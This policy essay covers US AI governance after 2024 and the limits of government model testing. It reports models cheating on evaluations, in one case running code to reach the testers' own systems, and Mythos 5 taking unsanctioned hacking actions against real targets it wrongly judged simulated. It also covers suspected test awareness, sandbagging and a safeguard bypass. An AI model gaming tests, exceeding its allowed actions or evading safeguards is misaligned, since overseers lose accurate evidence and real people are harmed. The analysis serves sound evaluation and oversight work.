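Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a missed chance to prepare, but he did not dismiss the risk. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he said he disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks.

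The Trump administration's statements are much better evidence. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*). The repeal ended companies' duty to submit safety test results, so officials lost a source of information. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

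In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). In August David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, began a post with "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He argued that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave all the others behind, whereas the leading models were clustering around similar scores. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by November Sacks was talking of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

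Critics often summarise this position as a belief that models would become commodities, interchangeable products that give no company or country much of an edge. Mowshowitz credits the AI critic Gary Marcus with pointing out that Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen said this until shortly before the crisis, and therefore concluded that no preparation was needed. Sacks did not use the word in his post, and he allowed that things "could change". But he did write that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, which is close to that view.

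Sacks was largely right about the clustering. Less than three months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking abilities. But that was not reassuring, because several companies would then reach a dangerous level at about the same time. Sacks was responding to people who feared a single runaway superintelligence, and his post does little to address the worry that several ordinary products might soon be able to break into banks.

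The dismissal was also only partial, because the administration mocked the general fear but kept paying people to measure specific dangers. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. In the announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but told CAISI to continue its national security testing.

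### The reversal

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the White House was considering an executive order to keep future AI models from the public until they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, must approve new medicines. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who called the change "a 180".

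Even specialists did not expect the intervention. When The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a vetting system, Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, joked about how unlikely it was. He had some reason to be sceptical. The president was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up a voluntary review, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. Sacks, who had left his post in March, had telephoned Trump that morning to argue that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead.

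Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein told this story five days later in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). They thought the draft order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They granted that it had drawbacks, since it allowed for a 90-day review before release and would let officials choose which companies got early access. Without it, they warned, the government would respond to the next AI cyber threat with whatever a White House under pressure could put together quickly. They argued that opponents of careful vetting were in effect choosing "regulation that's indiscriminate and panicked later".

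Trump signed an order after all on 2 June. The think tank CSIS analysed it in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*. That reading was reasonable enough, but the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overturned it within days. By the end of the month, AI executives who had backed deregulation were asking for a formal framework, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Some were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. One adviser to the big developers said in a report carried by PYMNTS that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

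The sequence broadly fits the argument, but the second step needs correcting because the government did have testers. By early May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and it had apparently tested Fable before the recall. But dismissing the risk had left the government without any rule for what should follow from a test. In May, Mowshowitz wrote that CAISI's results had so far carried no consequences and asked whether a model could even fail.

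Officials also had some time to prepare. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, nine weeks before the recall, and they spent much of that time arguing over whether to have even a voluntary review. Sacks's phone call alone does not explain the lack of a procedure. Officials needed two months after the June signing to finish the review framework, so an order signed on 21 May would not have produced one by 12 June either. To have a working procedure by then, they would have had to begin before Mythos existed, when most of the administration still thought the fears were overblown.

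### Why skilled testers are not enough

An invented example shows why it matters whether a government lacks good tests, a fixed standard or both. Suppose officials could score a model's danger on a single scale and planned to block anything above 50. A new model's true risk is 40, so they should allow it. But they see only a test result, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, officials wrongly block the model about 2% of the time, because the result must be two standard deviations too high. With cruder tests and a standard deviation of 20, they wrongly block it 31% of the time.

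Now suppose that the tests are good but nobody has written the threshold down. It depends on who is in the room and what was in the news that week, so it varies around 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If the two kinds of variation are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With *s* for the test error, *t* for the variation in the threshold and *Z* for a standard normal variable:

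P(wrongly blocked) = P(*Z* > 10 / √(*s*² + *t*²))

For *s* = 5 and *t* = 15 the square root is about 15.8, and officials wrongly block the model 26% of the time.

| | Threshold fixed at 50 | Threshold varies (standard deviation 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Good tests (standard deviation 5) | 2% | 26% |
| Crude tests (standard deviation 20) | 31% | 34% |

A government that starts with crude tests and a shifting threshold gains little from improving only one of them. Better tests alone cut the rate of mistakes from 34% to 26%, and a fixed threshold alone cuts it to 31%, while doing both cuts it to 2%. Even perfect tests would leave the rate at 25% if the threshold kept shifting.

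People who worry more about dangerous models than about delayed ones share this interest because, by symmetry, officials wrongly allow a model with a true risk of 60 as often as they wrongly block the model with a true risk of 40.

In practice, danger can't be measured on a single scale, and errors can lean in one direction. Officials who have just had a fright may set the threshold for blocking a model too low for everyone, which would wrongly block more models and wrongly release fewer. But the example does suggest that the trouble in June may have been with the threshold. CAISI's tests may have been fairly good, but the threshold depended on what half a dozen senior officials thought on a Friday afternoon.

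### The Covid comparison

Mowshowitz illustrates his argument with the pandemic. In January 2020 some people warned that a new virus would spread around the world unless governments acted quickly, and that lockdowns might follow. Others called them doomers. By February they were obviously right, but the authorities still did very little. In March the United States locked down under rules that officials improvised. He says it would be absurd to blame the lockdowns on the people who had warned of them. He adds that when vaccines arrived, governments slowed the rollout so that favoured groups got them first, which resembles the White House's approval of early customers for GPT-5.6.

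The Covid comparison is most useful for showing how people misjudge fast growth. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* also uses Covid as an example, along with solar power. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar's growth would level off or fall, while it kept growing at roughly 25% a year. Some of the people who dismissed Covid in early 2020 were epidemiologists. Experts acting in good faith can evidently make this mistake, so we need not assume that Sacks or Vance was being cynical.

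South Korea's experience supports the link between preparation and milder measures. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its laws so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in 2020 it never imposed a national lockdown. But New Zealand took Covid-19 seriously early on and still locked down more strictly than most countries. And American officials improvised even though an international index had ranked the United States in 2019 as the country best prepared for an epidemic.

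The parable also differs from the AI case in how visible the harm was. By March 2020 people were dying and anyone could count the deaths, but nobody had shown that Fable had harmed anyone by 12 June 2026, so officials were acting on a forecast. Without a death toll to settle the argument, good tests matter more for AI than the parable suggests.

Acting late also does less harm with a model like Fable than with a virus. Anthropic ran Fable on computers it controlled and could switch it off within hours. A government that waits too long to contain a virus cannot undo its spread. The pandemic is a better comparison for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

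Anthropic warned about dangerous AI while building and selling it, whereas the people who warned about Covid had not made the virus. It is therefore fairer than the parable makes it seem to ask how Anthropic's warnings affected the officials who heard them.

### Other explanations

Nathan Lambert suspects that without Anthropic's constant alarming messages, including comparisons with nuclear weapons, this style of government would not have appeared for another 6 to 12 months of AI progress. His figure is a guess, but officials did repeat the company's language, as Sacks did when he defended the order against Fable.

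Lambert's view and Mowshowitz's are compatible. The warnings may have brought the intervention forward, while the lack of preparation determined what officials did when it came. Lambert writes that the government was not ready and now felt it had to act fast to make up for lost time. Unlike Mowshowitz, he finds the earlier dismissal mostly reasonable for models that only answered questions. He also thinks that spokespeople at the leading companies used such strong language about weak models that they had nothing stronger left when the models improved. If so, the people who exaggerated the warnings share some responsibility for the dismissal.

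A harsher charge is that safety advocates got what they asked for. Mowshowitz quotes Matjaž Leonardis, who accused him of spending months trying to legitimise government control of AI and then objecting to it. Andreessen wrote something similar and then deleted it. The charge is partly true. Mowshowitz favours a well-designed system of approval before release for the biggest models, and he told readers when Trump signed the June order that they should be happy with it compared with the alternatives. He mentioned the risk of abuse at the time, and now concedes that it materialised quickly. He also concedes that a government never delivers the version of a policy its supporters had in mind.

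But the charge is wrong about where the power came from. Officials stopped Fable with export-control law, which existed long before anyone campaigned for AI safety, and the June order expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. SB 1047 would have given a state attorney general some documents and a right to sue, neither of which would have let the White House approve OpenAI's customers one at a time. The advocates may have made intervention more respectable, but the administration used a power it already had.

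Perhaps any government would have intervened, prepared or not. The pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes argued that anyone who has watched *Terminator* can see why a state would want to seize "military grade AI". Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, thinks part of the government understood what these models could do and wanted to use them to its own advantage. Mowshowitz partly agrees, writing that something like this was bound to happen around this time. If they are right, preparation would not have prevented an intervention, but it could have changed how the government intervened, which is what most of the complaints are about. Chilson, who wants less regulation than Mowshowitz does, argued in the spring that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than a formal regime because they favour well-connected firms.

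Britain is a weak test of whether dismissing a risk leads to abrupt intervention. It began testing frontier models early and has seized nothing, but it had little to seize because most of the companies it tests are American.

Animosity towards Anthropic, rather than a lack of preparation, could explain the June order. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI, and Transformer reports that hostility to the company was part of the reason. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that animosity isn't the whole explanation, though it may still explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly. Rules fixed in advance would have left less room for hostility to influence the decision, so the two explanations overlap.

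A change of personnel may matter more than any of these. Sacks left in late March, and Tech Brew (2026) reports that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over his role and were more concerned with security. Sacks never really changed his mind. He defended the order against Fable, but by the end of June he was warning that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *Trump's pro-AI divide* (2026). So one group of officials saw no need for rules, and a different group then had to manage without them. This makes the argument that dismissing a risk leads to abrupt intervention more convincing, because it does not depend on officials suddenly changing their minds.

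### Crises with and without a draft in the drawer

American policy often changes abruptly even when nobody is denying a risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described the pattern to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", biologists' term for long periods of little change broken by short bursts of evolution. Nothing may happen for a while, he said, until capabilities increase and "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked". If he is right, the abruptness of June needs no special explanation. Congress and the White House have many other things to do, so a risk that everyone acknowledges can wait for years until a crisis makes it a priority.

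The FDA, which Hassett held up as the model for AI, got its power over new drugs in this way. In the autumn of 1937 an American company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require drug companies to test their products for safety. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label read "elixir", which implied that the drug contained alcohol when it did not. Like the Commerce Department in 2026, the FDA used a law that barely applied to the danger.

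The next June, Congress passed a statute that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and let them proceed if the FDA did not object within a set time. Congress could act that quickly because supporters had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933. Industry opposition had stalled it for years, until the deaths led Congress to strengthen the bill's drug rules and pass it.

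This case supports part of Mowshowitz's argument and qualifies the rest. Years of resistance did end in a rushed response with a poorly suited tool. But the rush was short and produced a lasting law, because people had kept working on a draft even while they were losing. A government can apparently neglect a risk for a long time and still respond well if somebody has already drafted a law. SB 1047 might have served as that draft in 2026, but it was a state bill, and two years of attacks had made its ideas hard for anyone in Washington to adopt.

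### How much one case can prove

There are at least five possible explanations for the outcome in 2026, and nobody can rerun the year with a prepared government to test them. Details of the case still count against some of them. GPT-5.6 makes it hard to believe that animosity explains everything, and the use of export law makes it hard to blame SB 1047's supporters. But these details cannot show how much better a prepared government would have done.

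Frazier and Rozenshtein published their prediction 17 days before the recall, so it is worth more than explanations that came afterwards. But it was not very exact, because they expected a panic after an actual threat, such as the release of a model that exploited unknown software flaws on a large scale. The government acted on a disputed report of a bypass, which suggests that it was even more ready to overreact than they thought.

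Selection bias also weakens the argument, because people remember the dismissed risks that turned out to be real and forget the many that came to nothing. If AI models had stopped improving in 2025, as some of Sacks's allies expected, ignoring the warnings would have looked sensible and saved some money. The argument therefore applies only to risks that keep growing while officials ignore them, and in 2025 the dispute was over whether AI was one of those.

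Officials' decisions have become only partly more orderly since June, although they have had time to prepare, which suggests that lack of preparation was not the only reason they improvised. The administration finished its review framework in August, but Senate Democrats were still complaining of "unpredictable" governance on the day it met the companies (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at CAISI's successor had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence. Lack of preparation explains a rushed letter in June fairly well, but it does not explain why a finished framework was still secret two months later. The more likely reason is that some officials prefer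 to keep their discretion.

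## What can testing tell a government about a model?

A government that restricts a model is predicting that some people would use it to do harm they could not have done otherwise. Nobody can test a prediction like that directly. Testers measure things that stand in for it, and for a hacking threat the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Officials describe a threat, such as a criminal gang using a model to take over a hospital's network.
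2. Testers build tasks that represent the threat, such as breaking into a simulated network.
3. They try to get the model's best performance by switching off its safeguards and giving it good tools and plenty of time.
4. They compare the result with what human experts and existing models can do.
5. They switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them.
6. Somebody judges how much harm would follow if the public had the model.

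Officials need to answer three different questions: whether the model can do the harmful thing, whether a user can get it to, and whether that adds to what people can already do. A government has little reason to restrict a model that can take over a network but refuses everyone who asks, or one that helps anyone but only with attacks that a free model already makes easy. A report about either model could still easily frighten officials.

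### Can the model do it?

UK AISI tests narrow hacking skills with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Real attacks chain dozens of steps together, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

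With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced that result. The average number of steps is a better guide because it draws on every attempt.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. Whether this applies to the hospital depends on the size of its network and how well it is defended. Failures can mislead too. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial machinery, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the machinery.

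A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An official who had read only the April report would have thought that no model could yet finish Cooling Tower.

Results also depend on how much work the testers let a model do. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In its April tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens on the easier puzzles, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the simulated networks. Scores on the simulated networks were still rising at the limit.

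Testers also count successes differently. UK AISI's puzzle scores measure how often a single attempt succeeds, while OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five would score 20% by UK AISI's method and about 97% by OpenAI's.

To compare models with people, UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For this calculation it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the new ones can do. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos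 Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but it is hard to tell by how much, because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Cheating can raise a model's score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. UK AISI also says that cheating seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In one of the institute's own tests, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. Asking models afterwards doesn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts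 by hand before publishing a score, which takes time.

Apart from cheating, most of these problems lead testers to underestimate how well a model can do the task they set. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task, once somebody has checked the transcripts for cheating, but a low score may only mean that nobody has tried hard enough to get the model to do it.

### Can a user get it to?

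To judge a model's safeguards, testers need the version that the public would use, with those safeguards on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much the results depend on the way testers phrase their requests. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it 10 tasks that involved building exploits step by step, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. An official who saw only the refusals would have thought the safeguards fairly strong. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards in a similar way, by asking it to fix flaws in some code.

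CAISI had published comparisons of this kind before. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures are useful, but they measure compliance, which is only part of the danger. For instance, CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 scored whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long but useless instructions would do badly on it.

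Testers also need to report how much effort a bypass takes. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If it missed 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can ban an account that keeps trying, so the true figure may be far lower. But an official can't judge from the block rate alone how hard a determined attacker would find it to bypass the classifier.

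With open-weight models the question nearly answers itself, because anyone who has downloaded the model can train the refusals out of it.

### Does that add to what people can already do?

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives results for several models on two hacking tests. CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
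|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive), share solved | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench), share of goals reached | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |

Mythos Preview does no better than GPT-5.5 on the puzzles, but it is well ahead on ExploitBench. In that test, CAISI gave each model a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for the flaw, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better on UK AISI's expert puzzles, scoring 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert puzzles, more than four points higher, so a three-point gap between two models means very little.

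In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. People had disagreed about whether Mythos was special partly because some tests had used an early version of it, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

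Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. In curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

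An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, so a big improvement in exploit building alone is still dangerous. Such an improvement suggests where officials should look for marginal risk and which tests can mislead them. In August, for example, Z.ai announced that its newer model GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym nearly useless for separating the best models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models.

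### Applying the questions to Fable

Nobody seriously disputed that the model underneath Fable could hack. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, succeeded 36.7% of the time on a test of complete multi-step operations, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

The dispute was over how much of that ability Amazon's method gave a user. CAISI's figures suggest that using the method on the ExploitBench tasks could settle this. If Fable scored near Mythos Preview's 57%, officials would have been right that the method unlocked everything. If it scored 41% or less, the method would have given users little that GPT-5.5 could not do. Hacking puzzles would not have helped, because GPT-5.5 does at least as well on them as Mythos Preview. CAISI was running ExploitBench within weeks of the order, so the government could probably have done this test.

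CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with some of its safeguards off, so the 41% may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it. A fair comparison would be between Fable with the bypass and GPT-5.5 as the public could use it, and that would have needed one more measurement.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is still the best evidence of what the finding added. The Center for AI Safety pointed out, however, that Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too risky for the public, so if people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, Fable might be too risky as well. The argument is sound, but it too depends on how far the bypass went. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, conceded that the White House might turn out to be right and that nobody could rule it out without verifying the technical claims.

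In much of the June argument, Sacks and Anthropic were addressing different questions. Sacks reasoned from what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic responded with what Amazon had extracted, and both could be right.

### How much time can a restriction buy?

Restricting an American model does much less good once anyone can download a comparable one. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That estimate used AISI's own tasks and somewhat older models.

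At that pace, officials who restrict a closed model in April should expect an open equivalent by October or November. A model as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview might take longer to match, and UK AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. A restriction could also lengthen the gap if open developers learn from the closed model's answers. Still, half a year or so is a reasonable guess at the most time a government can gain by restricting a model, and the 18 days without Fable were about 9% of that.

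Tom Uren thinks the gap is already too small to matter (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). That seems too strong, because the rise in recorded vulnerabilities suggests that defenders with a good model and the money to run it can find a great many flaws in two months.

Finding a flaw is only useful if the fix reaches users in time. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same with a downloaded model, so no restriction on Fable or GPT-5.6 would have prevented it. Faster updates would do more against that threat than delaying a model's release.

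### When a model suspects a test

Some evaluations, which developers call alignment evaluations, check whether a model behaves as people intend when nobody has asked it to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company while testers watch for attempts to sabotage safety research. Testers learn little if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

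There is growing concern that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily act on that thought. Anthropic's audits found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a government cannot know how far to discount a good test result.

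A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, as UK AISI discovered in July. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with safeguards off and internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is fake. Good behaviour in such a setting deserves less weight.

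Hacking tests face a narrower version of the problem. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test to look less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. In the cheating that UK AISI recorded, models were instead trying to raise their scores. Even so, testers can't assume that a model with a low score did its best.

### Narrow tests and short visits

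Most of the figures governments have published on dangerous abilities concern hacking. Nobody can write a test for a threat they haven't imagined, so a model can pass every existing test and still be dangerous in some other way. Testing a model just before release is also too late for some dangers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model and its own staff and systems are using it.

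Outside testers often get limited access as well. METR (2026) used Mythos 5.2 remotely, with some further information from Anthropic, to judge how well the model could do AI research. It recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. For a fuller picture, METR refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more inside information. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. UK AISI is concerned that as companies release models faster, outside testers will not have time to check their results properly.

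A government may get no test results, because testing can stop and, in a voluntary system, a company can choose not to submit its model. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking evaluations. It resumed most of its work only around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). During the pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

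### Would companies hide what their models can do?

If a government bans every model that scores above a certain line on a hacking test, a company whose model is near the line has a reason to make it score lower, and it can do so without lying. It can submit an early checkpoint, allow fewer tokens or count only single attempts. It could also train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble well-known tests. UK AISI's two rounds of testing with Mythos Preview show how much the choice of version alone can affect a score. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic chose the earlier version to get a lower score, but another company could choose one for that reason.

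In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Government testers can check for similar cheating by an AI company by testing a model again after its release and comparing the scores, provided the company lets them switch off the same safeguards both times.

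Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do. Defenders will pay for a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws, and when OpenAI announced that most customers couldn't have GPT-5.6 Sol yet, it also advertised that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview. In June, OpenAI apparently wanted to promote its model more than it feared a restriction. That could change now that companies have seen that a high score may lead to one.

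The temptation is weaker when a high score leads to something milder than a ban, such as stronger safeguards or a slower release, and weaker still if the testers, rather than the company, choose the model version and the token budget. Some temptation remains even then, because a short delay still costs the company money.

### What would remain after a perfect test

If testers could remove every error described so far, they would know exactly what a model can do, how much effort a user needs to make it do those things, and what other models already offer. Officials would still have to forecast how many people would attempt attacks and how quickly defenders would patch their systems. These are factual questions that testing a model can't answer.

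Even with a perfect forecast, officials would still have a choice to make. Suppose releasing one model would certainly cause ten serious break-ins a year, while releasing a second has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 a year and otherwise would cause none. The expected number is ten in both cases. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe would prioritise restricting the second model, while someone who thinks we owe more to people who will certainly suffer would prioritise restricting the first. Further testing would not show which of them is right.

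Officials must also decide which benefits to weigh against the risks. The skill that lets Mythos Preview build exploits also lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of work. How many delayed repairs are worth one prevented break-in? Should American officials count the repairs that foreign companies could not make? Officials must also decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is mixed. Sacks and Amodei could have agreed on every number in Amazon's report and still disagreed about whether Anthropic had to show that Fable was safe or the government had to show that it was dangerous.

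## What staff and money does an evaluation body need?

An evaluation body spends most of its money on staff, because a test score means little until people have tried hard to get the model's best performance and then checked how it reached its answers. The American body, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), is poorly resourced for this work, with less than a third of the staff of Britain's UK AISI and between a sixth and an eighth of the money.

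### The people it needs

Machine-learning engineers run the model and build its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. The Washington think tank IFP, which costed CAISI's duties in May 2026, says evaluators have to experiment with scaffolding to find out what a model can do. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved the task properly, found the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

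Offensive-security specialists, who break into systems for a living, design the hacking tasks and judge whether success on a small simulated network would carry over to a real one, such as a hospital's. Biologists can tell whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory. CAISI's test of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did not measure this. Testing safeguards takes a different skill, because the tester has to find wording that gets a model to give a forbidden answer. The recall of Fable 5 depended on a finding of that kind. A statistician can keep the other staff from drawing overly strong conclusions from only ten attempts.

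Some staff need security clearances to read intelligence about who is trying to misuse models. Requiring clearances slows hiring and shrinks the pool of candidates. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* says that candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. American clearances generally go only to citizens, and many machine-learning researchers in the United States are not citizens. An evaluation body can avoid some of this hiring by working with agencies that already employ the specialists, as IFP expects CAISI to do when it builds its chemical, biological and nuclear tests.

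Lawyers and writers turn the results into advice that a cabinet secretary can use at short notice. The programme manager in the British advertisement is a less obvious hire, but probably just as necessary. This person has to turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan, and recommend stopping work that is not making progress. The institute does not require a machine-learning researcher for the job, but does want somebody who can challenge the researchers. IFP allows for one leader, manager or other support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

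### Two budgets, four figures

Two published comparisons of the CAISI and UK AISI budgets are both sound, but their figures differ because they count different things. In the summer, Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15m for the year and UK AISI almost six times as much. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's budget at $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

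Congress gave CAISI $10m for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10m loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computing. Adding half of the loan to the 2026 funding gives $15m.

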